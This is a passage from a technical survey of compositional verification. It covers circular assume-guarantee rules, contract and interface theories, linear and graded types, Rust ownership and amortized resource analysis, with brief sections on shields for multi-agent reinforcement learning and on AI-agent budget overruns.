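- **Operands:** if an instruction enters at time t, its operands eventually arrive.
- **Results:** if an instruction enters at time t, it eventually produces a result.

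The proof of the result property at time t assumes the operand property at time t. The proof of the operand property at time t assumes the result property only for times before t, which is enough because an instruction that produces an operand always enters before the one that uses it. The circular argument is sound because the cycle includes a step back in time.

The proof reduced to five model-checking problems, the largest with 20 state variables. A 233 MHz computer solved them in 3.2 seconds, and the proof holds for any number of registers, waiting instructions and execution units.

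### True conclusions that the rules miss

A sound rule may still fail to prove some true conclusions. Namjoshi and Trefler found simple examples for several circular rules, including McMillan's. In one, two programs juggle four tokens. Program 1 has variables l₁ and r₁ for its left and right hands, and program 2 has l₂ and r₂. All four start out true, and at each step the values move around a circle:

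- l₁ takes the old value of r₂.
- r₁ takes the old value of l₁.
- l₂ takes the old value of r₁.
- r₂ takes the old value of l₂.

No variable ever becomes false, so l₁ and l₂ are always true. But McMillan's rule can't prove this from the properties "l₁ is true" and "l₂ is true" alone, because the next value of l₁ comes from r₂, which neither property constrains.

The remedy is to add auxiliary assertions, here that r₁ and r₂ are true. Programmers do the same when an invariant is too weak to prove by itself. Namjoshi and Trefler built such assertions into a new circular rule and proved it sound and complete.

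Another of their examples shows a limitation of using only safety parts, as Abadi and Lamport's rules do. One program keeps copying y into x. The other keeps setting y to true, and can make it false again only when x is true. As long as both programs keep running, x is true infinitely often. The proof relies on y being true infinitely often, but that is a pure liveness property, so its safety part is empty.

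Namjoshi and Trefler also showed that any proof that uses their circular rule can be turned into a non-circular proof, and vice versa. For the two processes that copy each other's flags, let A be "x stays 0 at least one step longer than y". The process that writes x satisfies A without any assumption. Given A, the process that writes y guarantees that both flags are always 0. The non-circular rule then proves the same for the two processes together, and the induction over time happens inside the check of the process that writes y.

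The translation can require a lot of computation in practice, although they call it efficient. Their bound on the complexity of model checking rises from 2ᵏ to 2²ᵏ times the size of the larger component, where k depends on the length of the formulas. For k = 10, the factor grows from about a thousand to about a million.

### Maier's impossibility theorem

*Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* (Maier, 2003) proves a result that seems to contradict the existence of Namjoshi and Trefler's rule. Maier's definitions of the terms explain the apparent contradiction.

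Maier calls a rule circular if its conclusion does not follow from its premises by logic alone, so it needs a side condition to exclude unsound cases. The rule is *compositional* if neither its premises nor its side condition requires checking both components together. The side condition may combine separate yes-or-no tests, but each test may involve only one component and the properties in the proof. The rule is *complete* if the side condition holds whenever the premises and the conclusion are true.

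The following example is based on one of Maier's constructions. For each number i, component Cᵢ either outputs the letter a forever or outputs exactly i a's and then only b's. When two components run together, they must output the same letter at every step. C₃ can switch to b only after three a's and C₅ only after five, so together they never output b. Two copies of C₃ can both switch after three a's.

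If both guarantees are "b never appears", the premises of the simple circular rule are true for every pair of components, because each component satisfies the guarantee by assuming it. The side condition alone must therefore hold for every pair with different switching times and fail for every pair with the same switching time.

No compositional side condition can do this. A fixed number of yes-or-no tests has only finitely many possible sets of results, but there are infinitely many components, so two of them, say C₃ and C₅, must produce the same results when placed first in the pair. The side condition then can't distinguish (C₃, C₅), which it must accept, from (C₅, C₅), which it must reject. Maier proves this for every circular rule of this kind, as long as there are infinitely many such components.

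A rule can avoid the problem by letting the prover choose extra assertions that do not appear in the conclusion. It then counts as complete in a different sense: whenever the conclusion is true, *some* choice of assertions makes the premises true. Namjoshi and Trefler's rule is complete in this sense, and so is CIRC-AG, which Abd Elkader (2016), in *Automated Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, uses to prove a safety property P:

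from `M₁ satisfies g₂ ▷ g₁`, `M₂ satisfies g₁ ▷ g₂` and `g₁ ∥ g₂ satisfies P`, infer `M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies P`.

No premise mentions both M₁ and M₂. For C₃ and C₅, the prover can choose g₁ to be "b starts after exactly three a's or never" and g₂ to be "b starts after exactly five a's or never". Both can hold only if b never appears, so the third premise is true.

Abd Elkader's main example is a sender and a receiver that should alternate between "send" and "acknowledge". An unexpected acknowledgment can make the sender misbehave, and an unexpected message can do the same to the receiver, so neither ensures the right order alone. Two assertions are enough:

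- g₁: the sender never sends twice without an acknowledgment in between.
- g₂: the receiver never acknowledges unless a message has arrived since its last acknowledgment.

Each component maintains its own assertion for one step longer than the other does, and the two assertions together force the events to alternate.

In the completeness proof for CIRC-AG, g₁ and g₂ are the components themselves, without the actions that matter to neither the other component nor P. The prover may then have to check nearly the whole system, as with the non-circular rule. Maier describes the trade-off as simpler checks but a harder search for the proof. Algorithms can now do some of that search.

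### Mistakes in hardware verification

Chip designers routinely use circular reasoning, and some use it incorrectly. Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues (2015) report in *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice* that engineers often avoid McMillan's rule because it is hard to maintain an order over many properties and to write the required formulas in the industry's standard language. Instead, they use the simple circular rule, proving each module's properties while assuming all the properties of its neighbors. This rule is unsound for liveness.

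One team's design connected two modules through AXI4, a common standard for communication on a chip. The master module requests reads and writes, and the slave module responds. The engineers wanted to prove that:

- the master eventually accepts every write response;
- after sending the first part of a read response, the slave eventually sends the last part.

Each module kept its read and write responses in a single queue. In a simplified version of the design, the master's queue has two places and fills up with the first part of a read response and one write response. The master can't process the write response until the read is complete, so its queue stays full. The slave has a second write response waiting ahead of the last part of the read, so neither module can proceed.

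Both liveness properties pass when the engineers check each module under the assumption that the other behaves correctly, but a check of the whole system finds the deadlock. When Agarwal and colleagues tried the checks that McMillan's rule would require, those checks failed, so the rule would not have supported the false conclusion that both properties hold for the whole system.

They also replaced "eventually" with a time limit, which turns a liveness property into a safety property. With the master's limit set to 8 clock cycles, the slave's proof failed if the slave's limit was 11 or less, and the master's proof failed if the slave's limit was 10 or more, so no slave limit let both proofs pass. Other limits for the master gave similar results. Time limits therefore exposed the deadlock without requiring an order over the properties, but engineers have to choose limits long enough to allow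 all legitimate behavior.

Safety proofs can also go wrong. In another design, module A sends packets to module B, which stores up to 8 of them. A four-bit counter tracks the number stored. A must never make the count exceed 8, and B must never remove a packet when the count is 0.

Suppose B has a bug and removes a packet from an empty store. The counter wraps around from 0 to 15, which violates A's property one cycle later. Engineers assume A's property when they check B, so the trace that shows the bug cannot continue without violating that assumption. Some verification tools discard such traces and report that B is correct. These tools in effect use Abadi and Lamport's older definition, which allows a component to violate its guarantee if its assumption fails later. Agarwal and colleagues fixed the problem by restating A's property as "if the count is 8, A does not send", which B's bug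 cannot violate.

Signals that pass through a module within a single clock cycle cause a different error. Suppose B copies A's signal f to its output g without delay. An engineer proves that f is always 1 by assuming that g is always 1 and that g is 0 whenever f is 0. These assumptions imply the conclusion no matter what A does. The engineer then proves both assumptions about B by assuming that f is always 1. All the assumptions concern the same moment, so they form the kind of cycle that McMillan's order forbids. The tools that Agarwal and colleagues used gave no warning.

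### Keeping several learning agents safe

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) applies circular contracts to AI agents that learn by trial and error. Each agent has a *shield*, which blocks actions that could lead to a safety violation.

In their smallest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. If each shield must guard against anything the other agent might do, both must block 1. The agents are then safe but can never reach the best outcome, in which agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0. If agent 2's contract requires it always to choose 0, agent 1's shield can safely allow 1.

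In a larger example, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third runs to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until someone reaches the goal. Without contracts, the runner's shield must assume the others might leave their plates, so it keeps the runner out of the doorways. The runner can go through if contracts require the others to stay.

Adalat and colleagues allow each agent to rely on the obligations of all the others. An earlier method let an agent rely only on agents that came before it in a fixed order. To make the circular version sound, they check the whole set of obligations at once:

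1. The obligations together must imply the safety requirement for the whole system.
2. An algorithm finds the largest set of states in which no obligation has failed and every agent has at least one permitted action, such that every combination of permitted actions leads back into the set.
3. The starting state must belong to that set.

The theorem states that the system then stays safe for as long as the agents take only permitted actions. The proof shows by induction on time that this set is invariant.

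The shields can run without communicating if each agent can work out its own permitted actions from what it observes. During training, an algorithm may switch to another certified set of obligations to improve performance, but only between episodes, when the environment resets. In three of the six test environments, contract shields could enforce the chosen safety requirement but no independent shields could.

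The method covers only safety properties and needs a finite model that captures every safety-relevant outcome of the agents' actions. It is also not compositional in Maier's sense, because the certificate comes from a search over the environment combined with every agent's obligation. State explosion can therefore still be a problem. The standard test environments had only two or three learning agents each.

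## Contracts and interface theories

A proof rule can show that components with known contracts work together. A company that builds cars or aircraft from other companies' parts also has to use contracts to check whether a supplier's part is at least as good as the one it ordered, predict what two parts will do together, and specify the part it still lacks, often before any part exists. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) develops an algebra of contracts for these tasks. It describes how carmakers and aerospace firms began buying entire subsystems from suppliers, which contributed to errors that were found only during integration and caused delays and extra costs.

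### Contracts as pairs of sets

A *behavior* is a record of one run, such as a trace. If time doesn't matter, it can be one value for each variable. The algebra treats a component M as the set of behaviors it allows. When two components run together, only the behaviors that both allow can happen, so composition is the intersection of the two sets.

A contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviors. A contains the behaviors in which the assumption holds, and G contains those in which the guarantee holds. M satisfies the contract if

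M ∩ A ⊆ G,

which means that every behavior of M that satisfies the assumption also satisfies the guarantee. An environment E satisfies the contract if E ⊆ A.

For example, a power supply takes in a mains voltage m and puts out a voltage v. Its contract assumes that m is between 200 and 240 and guarantees that v is between 11 and 13. If m is 100, the contract allows any v. Replacing the guarantee with "v is between 11 and 13, or m is outside its range" would therefore not change which power supplies satisfy the contract.

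Any contract can be put in *saturated form* by replacing G with G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A contains every behavior outside A. Two contracts with the same environments and the same satisfying components have the same saturated form, so engineers can compare contracts by comparing sets. The saturated G is the largest component that satisfies the contract, so checking whether M satisfies the contract only requires checking M ⊆ G. All formulas below are for saturated contracts.

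These pairs can express any safety or liveness property, but they can't express secrecy, which depends on what else a system could have done. *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) therefore extends the theory to "hypercontracts", whose assumptions and guarantees can describe a set of behaviors as a whole.

### Refinement

One contract refines another if any component built to the first can replace a component built to the second. (A, G) refines (A′, G′) if

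A′ ⊆ A and G ⊆ G′.

Refinement weakens the assumption and strengthens the guarantee. A power supply that accepts 100 to 240 volts and delivers 11.5 to 12.5 volts refines the one above, because it accepts every input the original did and its output stays within the original's range.

The two conditions point in opposite directions because the environment supplies the inputs and receives the outputs. A replacement that accepted only 220 to 240 volts could fail on a mains voltage of 210, which the old contract allowed. A replacement that delivered up to 15 volts could damage equipment designed for 13. Henzinger's lecture slides *Interface-based Design 2* show that this form of refinement is necessary for suppliers to work independently. Each supplier can then refine its own contract without consulting the others, and the finished parts will still fit together.

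### Composing two contracts

Suppose the power supply feeds a controller, which also depends on the temperature t and puts out a signal s:

| | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | 200 ≤ m ≤ 240 | 11 ≤ v ≤ 13 |
| Controller | 10 ≤ v ≤ 14 and 0 ≤ t ≤ 50 | 0 ≤ s ≤ 5 |

For contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂), the contract of the pair is

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬G.

The guarantee is that both components keep their contracts. As Benveniste and colleagues explain, each component is part of the other's environment, so each guarantee can relax the other's assumption. Adding ¬G to A₁ ∩ A₂ does this, because the outside world then doesn't have to satisfy A₁ ∩ A₂ when a component has broken its own contract. A₁ ∩ A₂ alone would make the outside world responsible for v, which it does not control.

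Suppose m and t are both within their ranges. There are two cases:

- If v is between 10 and 14, both components' assumptions hold, so the behavior is in A₁ ∩ A₂.
- If v is outside that range, the power supply has broken its guarantee, so the behavior is in ¬G.

The system's assumption therefore holds whatever v is. But if t is 60, the power supply can deliver 12 volts as its contract requires, and the controller's assumption still fails. No component has broken its contract, so the behavior is outside A. The same is true if m is out of range and v is 12 anyway. The outside world must therefore keep m between 200 and 240 and t between 0 and 50, and the system then guarantees that s is between 0 and 5. The power supply's guarantee satisfies the controller's assumption about voltage, but neither component controls the temperature.

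If the power supply guaranteed only 9 to 13 volts, it could deliver 9.5 without breaking its contract. The controller's assumption would then fail, and no choice of m and t could rule this out. Engineers could find this mismatch by checking the formula before they built either part.

The formula doesn't justify circular reasoning. If two processes each guarantee that their own flag stays 0 as long as the other's does, their composition still has to assume that at least one flag stays 0. Only an argument about the order of events, such as Abadi and Lamport's, can remove that assumption.

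### Several contracts for one component

Different teams often write contracts for the same component. One may specify what it computes and another how fast it must respond. The *conjunction* of their contracts is the least demanding contract that refines both:

A = A₁ ∪ A₂ and G = G₁ ∩ G₂.

The assumptions are joined by a union because the component must meet each guarantee whenever the matching assumption holds, even if the other assumption fails.

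Benveniste and colleagues give the example of a system with a control unit and a monitoring unit, either of which may fail. Its inputs *a* and *b* and its output *y* are each on or off. One contract assumes that the control unit works and guarantees that *y* is on exactly when *a* and *b* are both on. The other assumes that the monitoring unit works and guarantees that *y* is never on while *a* is off. Their conjunction assumes that at least one unit works, so it guarantees nothing if both fail.

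The payment certificates that Delattre and colleagues studied leave the same gap, and writing out the combined assumption makes it easy to see.

Conjunction also lets teams analyze different aspects of a large system separately. One team can compose all the timing contracts while another composes all the functional ones. Incer Romeo explains that the full system's contract always refines the conjunction of the two results, so each team's conclusions hold for the whole system. The teams may still miss guarantees that depend on timing and function together.

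### Specifying the missing part

A company may already have one component and need to know what to order to complete the system. The *quotient* answers this question. If the system's contract is (A, G) and the existing component's is (A₁, G₁), the missing component's contract has

assumption A ∩ G₁ and guarantee (A₁ ∩ G) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G₁).

The missing component may assume everything the system assumes, and also that the existing component meets its contract. It must guarantee what the system guarantees and what the existing component assumes. The quotient is the least demanding contract that suffices, because a contract refines the quotient exactly when its composition with the existing component's contract refines the system's contract.

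Suppose the company has the power supply and wants the complete system above. The quotient lets the controller assume that v is between 11 and 13 and that m and t are within their ranges, and it requires s to be between 0 and 5. The original contract required the controller to work from 10 to 14 volts. A cheaper controller that fails below 11 volts would violate that contract but satisfy the quotient, and the system would still work.

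Researchers found this formula only recently. In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) set out a general theory in which a contract is any pair of sets, one of acceptable environments and one of acceptable components. They derived the properties of refinement, conjunction and composition from that definition, so that the results would apply to many kinds of contract. But they reported that no quotient was known for assume-guarantee contracts. Incer Romeo and three coauthors published one the same year. *The Quotient in Preorder Theories* (2020) then showed that a single formula gives the quotient in several theories that otherwise look quite different.

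### Interfaces that forbid inputs

Many components also depend on the order of events. For example, a program must open a file before reading it. Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger introduced *interface automata* in 2001 to describe such requirements. An interface automaton is a diagram of states connected by steps, each of which is an input, an output or an internal action. The environment must not send an input when the component is in a state that has no step for it.

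When two interfaces run together, they are in an *error state* if one can send a message that the other can't accept. They are *compatible* if there is some environment in which they never reach an error state.

Henzinger's *Interface-based Design 3* describes a component that sends a client's message over a network. The network replies "ack" if the message arrived and "nack" if it didn't. After one nack, the component tries again. It reports "ok" to the client after an ack and "fail" after a second nack. The client's interface accepts "ok" but not "fail", so the component and client can reach an error state, but only if the network sends two nacks for the same message. They are therefore compatible, provided that the network never does so.

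An algorithm can find this requirement automatically:

1. Combine the two diagrams into one, in which each state is a pair of states.
2. Mark all the error states.
3. Mark every state from which the environment can't stop the pair from entering a marked state. Repeat until there are no more to mark.
4. If the starting state is marked, the interfaces are incompatible. Otherwise, delete the marked states. The remaining diagram is the interface of the pair.

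In the example, step 2 marks the state after the second nack, where the component is about to send "fail". Step 3 marks no other states, because the network chooses which reply to send. Deleting the marked state leaves an interface that does not accept a second nack, so whoever supplies the network knows that it must not send one.

For a client that opens the same file twice in a row, step 3 marks the starting state, because the client sends the second "open" on its own and no environment can prevent it.

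The algorithm solves a game between the environment, which chooses the inputs, and the pair of components, which chooses everything else. Its running time is proportional to the size of the combined diagram, so state explosion can still be a problem.

On the optimistic view, two components are compatible if they can work together without error in at least one environment. *Modal Interface Automata* (2013) contrasts this with a pessimistic view, in which any possibility of an error makes them incompatible. The pessimistic view suits a finished system whose environment nobody controls, while the optimistic view is more useful during design, when engineers can still choose the network.

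### Why a bare implication is too weak

Henzinger uses division to show how an interface differs from an ordinary description of what a component does. A divider with inputs x and y and output z satisfies the implication "if y is not 0, then z = x/y". If a client sends y = 0, the implication is *vacuously* true, meaning that it holds for any z because its condition is false. The divider still satisfies the implication, so a check would give no warning.

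In an interface, "y is not 0" is a requirement on the client. The divider can be connected to a client that guarantees y > 0, but not to one that guarantees only that y is an integer, because that integer could be 0.

The condition M ∩ A ⊆ G is also an implication, so set-based contracts have the same weakness if engineers check only the components. The separate requirement that the environment satisfy A protects against this, and that check was missing in the example of the overdrawn bank account.

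Cimatti, Dorigatti and Tonetta note in *OCRA* that many earlier methods treated a contract as a bare implication. Their tool also checks each part's environment. When an engineer splits a component into n parts, OCRA generates n + 1 conditions. The first requires the parts' contracts together to imply the original component's contract. Each of the other n requires the remaining parts and the outside world together to satisfy one part's assumption. The engineer can check all these conditions before anyone designs the parts in detail.

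### Do contracts hide enough?

A contract is supposed to let its users ignore what happens inside a component. The composition formula can defeat this purpose. In an example from Incer Romeo, two amplifiers are connected in series. The first assumes that its input i is smaller than 2 in magnitude and guarantees that its output o equals i. The second assumes that o is smaller than 1 in magnitude and guarantees that its own output equals o. Anyone using the pair needs to know only that |i| must be less than 1. But the formula gives an assumption with three alternatives, all of which mention o:

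- |i| < 2 and |o| < 1
- |i| < 2 and the first amplifier breaks its guarantee about o
- |o| < 1 and the second amplifier's output differs from o.

A user who can't see o can't check any of them.

The remedy is to keep only the inputs for which the assumption holds whatever the internal values are. For the amplifiers, an algorithm can use the first guarantee, o = i, to turn |o| < 1 into |i| < 1. Incer Romeo shows that the algorithm may use either component's guarantee to simplify the other's assumption, but using both at once would again be circular. The algorithm therefore checks which component's outputs feed the other.

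*Pacti* (2023) describes a tool that does these calculations and produces contracts that mention only the system's own inputs and outputs. The resulting contract can have a narrower assumption or a weaker guarantee than the exact composition. It is still safe to use, but it may lead engineers to reject a design that would have worked. The tool handles only constraints that are linear inequalities, such as 2x + y ≤ 10. These are enough for some practical work, such as the use of Pacti in *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024).

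Engineers also have to decide how much a contract should reveal. *A Theory of Synchronous Relational Interfaces* (Tripakis, Lickly and colleagues, 2010) gives three contracts for a divider, all of which require a nonzero divisor. The first also specifies the exact result, the second specifies only its sign, and the third leaves the result unspecified. The third lets the supplier change almost everything, but a user can prove very little from it. The bank faced the same choice when it decided whether its withdrawal contract should allow for a one-dollar fee.

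### Do contracts stay small?

A contract as complicated as its component would save no work. When Benveniste and colleagues tried to write out the full guarantee for their control and monitoring units, they got a "cumbersome formula, hardly understandable to the user", and left it out of the paper. That system has only two inputs, two possible faults and one output.

Notation is part of the problem. Incer Romeo recommends writing assumptions and guarantees as lists of requirements, as engineers already do, and deleting from the guarantees anything the assumptions already state. Saturated form is convenient for proofs but adds text that human readers don't need.

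Another response is to avoid writing one contract for everything. OCRA checks each split separately, so a large system arranged in many levels needs many small checks. Cimatti and colleagues report that it scales well with the number of splits, and that an industrial partner who tried it on a satellite's guidance system was pleased with the speed. They give no measurements. OCRA can prove that a split is correct when the contracts are written in a simple temporal logic. If they involve continuous quantities such as position or temperature, no algorithm can decide every case, so OCRA searches for counterexamples, and finding none does not always prove the split correct.

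None of this guarantees that a short contract exists. If the environment depends on nearly every detail of a component, the contract has to include those details. The algebra helps most when engineers have already divided the system so that each part depends on few details of the others.

### Contracts that are correct but useless

Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021), in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, used the proof assistant Coq to prove that the set formulas for refinement, conjunction and composition match the monograph's abstract definitions. The paper also shows why machine-checked proofs are useful, because its printed definition of conjunction swaps union and intersection, while the Coq version, which they proved correct, does not. For contracts that use different sets of variables, they defined composition but were still looking for a satisfactory theorem to show that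 the definition is correct.

Correct formulas can still produce a contract that no component can implement or no environment can satisfy. Kastenbaum and colleagues note that their composition operation does not rule this out and suggest that a tool should detect contradictory contracts before engineers compose them.

A useless component can also pass the basic check. The empty set is a subset of every set, so a "component" with no behaviors satisfies every contract. A model of the controller that includes no behaviors in which t is 30 would also satisfy its contract, even though a real controller can't stop the temperature from reaching 30. OCRA therefore has a separate check that a component accepts every input its assumed environment might send. It also checks for assumptions and guarantees that contradict themselves.

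Compatibility between interface automata is also a weak property, because it doesn't require that messages get a response. A network that accepts every message and never replies counts as a suitable environment, since it keeps the client and the sending component out of their error state.

Likewise, a controller that always outputs s = 0 satisfies the guarantee that s is between 0 and 5. To rule it out, the contract would have to state how s depends on t. Some interface theories can't express this because they describe inputs and outputs separately. Tripakis and colleagues designed theirs to express it, but they had to restrict feedback. An output can feed back into an input only if the component's contract at that moment doesn't depend on the input's current value.

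## Types that track resources across a sequence of operations

Suppose a manager approves one refund, and the refund program satisfies the triple `{approved} refund {the customer has the money}`. The program never changes the variable `approved`, so by the rule of constancy `approved` is still true afterward and satisfies the precondition for a second refund. A valid proof can chain a hundred refunds this way from one approval. The logic allows this because a proof can use a true statement any number of times, but the approval should be used up after one refund.

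A programmer could replace `approved` with a counter, but every specification would have to describe what happens to the counter. Some type systems do this bookkeeping automatically. A *type* is a label, such as "integer" or "open file", that a compiler can check before the program runs. A function's type is a small contract about what the function takes in and returns. In most languages, a value of type "permission to refund" has the same defect as `approved`. Orchard, Liepelt and Eades (2019) point out in *Quantitative Program Reasoning with Graded Modal Types* that most languages let programs copy and discard any data freely, even though some data represents things with rules of use, such as files and communication channels.

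### Copying and discarding

Jean-Yves Girard's linear logic (1987) restricts two rules that ordinary logic takes for granted:

- *Contraction* lets a proof copy an assumption and use it several times.
- *Weakening* lets a proof discard an assumption and never use it.

Without contraction, each refund needs its own approval. Liepelt, Marshall and Orchard (2026) explain in *Same Coeffect, Different Base* that linear logic keeps unlimited use as a special case. A proof must use an assumption written A exactly once, but may use one written !A any number of times.

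A program must use a value with a *linear* type exactly once. Granule, a research language built on linear types, therefore rejects a function that takes x and returns the pair (x, x). A program may use a value with an *affine* type at most once, so it can discard the value but not copy it.

A file handle, the value through which a program accesses an open file, shows the difference between affine and linear types. Each read consumes the handle and returns a new one, while closing the file consumes the handle and returns nothing. With either type, the compiler rejects a program that reads from a closed file, because no handle is left to read with. Only a linear type also makes the compiler reject a program that omits the closing step, though a program that loops forever before reaching that step can still pass. An affine type is enough for a one-time approval, since an unused approval does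 no harm.

### Ownership in Rust

Rust is the widely used language that works this way. Each value has one owner. When a program passes a value to another function or thread, ownership usually moves with it, and the compiler rejects any later use by the old owner. *RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a thread that sends a list to another thread and then tries to add an element to the list, which does not compile. Concurrent separation logic can express the same transfer of ownership, but someone has to write a proof.

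Rust's basic rule also forbids changing data through a reference that several parts of a program share. This rule is too strict for locks and some shared data structures, so Rust's libraries implement them with code marked "unsafe", for which the compiler's usual guarantees do not hold. The developers of these libraries must make sure that no program written in safe Rust can cause a memory error by using them.

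In 2015 two such libraries turned out to be incompatible. The first, `thread::scoped`, let a new thread work on its parent's data. It gave the parent a guard value, and when the parent discarded the guard, the guard's *destructor* (cleanup code) made the parent wait for the thread to finish. The second, `Rc`, lets several parts of a program share a value. It counts the references to the value and runs the destructor when the count reaches zero. But if two `Rc` values refer to each other, neither count reaches zero and their destructors never run. A program could put the guard into such a cycle, and the parent would then free memory that the thread was still using, without waiting for it to finish. *Leaking*, a chapter of Rust's guide to unsafe code, demonstrates the same failure with a simpler way to keep the guard's destructor from running.

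Each library worked under its own assumptions. `thread::scoped` relied on destructors always running, which treats the guard as linear, but Rust's types are affine. The Rust project could have restricted `Rc` or added a label for types that a program may safely forget. It chose the least disruptive option and declared that destructors might not run, which put `thread::scoped` at fault. A redesigned version returned in August 2022, according to wishawa's *Scoped threads in Rust, and why its async counterpart would be unsound*. The new function waits for the threads itself before it returns, so there is no guard to forget.

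Jung and colleagues worked out what a library with unsafe code has to prove. They gave each type a meaning in separation logic, stating what it is to own a value of that type. Their argument has three parts:

1. Rust's typing rules are correct under these meanings.
2. A complete program that satisfies the meanings never causes a memory error or other undefined behavior.
3. Each library with unsafe code satisfies the meaning of its own interface.

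They proved the first two once, in the Coq proof assistant. The third must be proved separately for each library, and they did this for versions of about ten, including `Rc` and several kinds of lock. Verified libraries can then work together without a joint proof, because each proof covers every client that respects the types. They also found a previously unknown bug in Rust. However, the proofs cover a simplified model of Rust that omits some language features and the weaker ordering of memory operations that real processors allow.

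### Counting uses

"At most once" can't express a limit of three messages. *Graded types* attach a count to each variable instead. Atkey (2018), in *Syntax and Semantics of Quantitative Type Theory*, set out one such system, based on earlier work by Conor McBride, and the programming language Idris 2 builds on it. Composition combines the counts in two ways:

- Addition: if one part of a program uses x twice and another part uses it three times, the two parts together use it five times.
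- Multiplication: if a function uses its argument twice, and computing the argument uses x three times, the call uses x six times.

In Atkey's rule for a function call, Γ₁ lists how often the function itself uses each variable, Γ₂ does the same for the argument, and π is the number of times the function uses its argument. The call then needs Γ₁ + πΓ₂.

Granule also accepts ranges as grades. In *Replicate, Reuse, Repeat*, Marshall and Orchard (2022) describe a function that takes a default value and uses it at most once, so the value's grade is 0..1. If a program passes the same default to this function twice, the default needs a grade of 0..2.

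The same arithmetic can enforce a limit on messages. In a simplified version of Granule's notation, suppose one team writes `alert`, which sends up to two messages over a channel, and another team writes `report`, which may send at most three:

```
alert  : Channel [0..2] → ()
report : Channel [0..3] → ()
```

The symbol `()` means that the function returns no useful value. The checker computes a range for whatever the second team puts inside `report`:

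| Inside `report` | Messages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `alert`, then one more message | 0..2 + 1..1 = 1..3 | accepted |
| `alert`, then `alert` again | 0..2 + 0..2 = 0..4 | rejected |
| `alert` for each of three customers | 3 × (0..2) = 0..6 | rejected |

One call to `alert` stays within the limit, so a yes-or-no check for "sends at most three messages" would pass each call separately. The types catch the problem because they carry the message count from one call to the next. The checker uses only `alert`'s type, so the first team can rewrite `alert` without affecting `report`, as long as it still sends at most two messages.

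The checker also rejects some harmless programs. Suppose `alert` sends two messages when a payment fails and none otherwise, and `report` calls it for two payments, only one of which can fail. The program never sends more than two messages, but the types add up to four.

Composition can also fail in the counting rules themselves. Atkey found that in McBride's original system, replacing a variable with an expression of the right type could produce a program that no longer type-checked. Marshall and Orchard describe another problem, in which a program makes the permitted number of uses but still gets stuck. Their program starts a process that sends the number 42 once, marks the resulting channel as usable twice, and receives from it twice. If the language starts a fresh process at each use, the program gets 42 from each and returns 84. Granule normally evaluates the expression once, so both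 uses share one channel, which carries only one message, and the second receive waits forever. Marshall and Orchard's solution forbids marking a newly created single-use channel in this way, and provides separate reusable channels on which each use is a single action, such as one send.

### Potential that pays for later steps

Assigning each operation a fixed worst-case count can greatly overestimate the total when an operation's resource use varies. For example, an outbox might have an `add` operation that stores a message without sending it and a `flush` operation that sends every stored message and empties the outbox. If a program adds 100 messages and flushes 50 times, any one flush could send all 100. Multiplying that worst case by the number of flushes gives a bound of 5,000, although the program can send at most 100 messages.

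*Amortized analysis* gets the better bound by letting cheap operations pay in advance for expensive ones. It assigns the data a *potential*, a stored amount that is never negative. *Type-Based Analysis of Logarithmic Amortised Complexity* (2021) defines the amortized cost of an operation as its actual cost plus the change in potential. If step i has actual cost cᵢ and changes the potential from Φᵢ₋₁ to Φᵢ, then its amortized cost is

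aᵢ = cᵢ + Φᵢ − Φᵢ₋₁.

When the steps are added up, every potential except the first and last cancels:

total actual cost = total amortized cost + Φ₀ − Φₙ.

Since Φₙ is at least 0, the actual cost can't exceed the total amortized cost plus the starting potential. For the outbox, let the potential be the number of stored messages:

| Operation | Messages stored afterward | Messages sent | Change in potential | Amortized cost |
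|---|---|---|---|---|
| `add` | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| `add` | 2 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| `add` | 3 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| `flush` | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| `add` | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| `flush` | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Each `add` counts as one message toward the bound and each `flush` counts as zero, regardless of earlier operations. The program with 100 adds and 50 flushes therefore sends at most 100 messages, whatever order the operations run in.

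*Automatic amortized resource analysis* puts the potential into the types. *Resource-Guided Program Synthesis* (2019) gives the example L¹(int), a list of integers that holds one unit of potential for each element. The outbox would be a list of this kind, with messages as its elements. The type system must again restrict copying, because a program could otherwise keep two copies of the list and send every message twice with only one unit of potential per message. It divides the potential between the copies, so such a program fails the check unless each message starts with two units.

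A tool can find the amounts of potential automatically. *Typable Fragments of Polynomial Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis* (2020) explains that the tool treats these amounts as unknowns, collects the linear inequalities that the program's steps impose on them, and passes the inequalities to a linear programming solver, which finds the best values that satisfy them. If p is the potential of each stored message, `flush` requires p ≥ 1 and `add` must supply p, so the smallest solution is p = 1. The inequalities stay linear even when the bound is a polynomial such as n². According to *Efficient Cost Bounds with Linear Maps* (2025), the tool can also choose a different type for the same function at each call, so the function's author does not have to guess how much potential later steps will need.

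A program can give back memory it has used, unlike messages it has sent. *Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis with the Quantum Physicist's Method* (2021) explains that the potential a function takes in bounds its peak use, and the difference between the potential it takes in and the potential it returns bounds its net use. If a function takes 10 units and returns 8, running it twice in a row requires 12 units rather than 20, because the second run can reuse the 8 that the first returned.

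No algorithm can find a bound for every program, since the general problem is undecidable. The bounds the method does find can be loose. The same 2021 paper reports that in earlier versions of the method, a branch in the code could double the required potential, and it proposes a fix.

### Budgets for AI agents

AI agents often pass work to other agents, and a budget is easy to copy by mistake. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases from public bug reports in which agent software overran its budget. In the most expensive case, a user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending. Khan also built a budget type in Rust, where spending from a budget consumes it and returns the remainder, and splitting a budget consumes it and returns two smaller ones.

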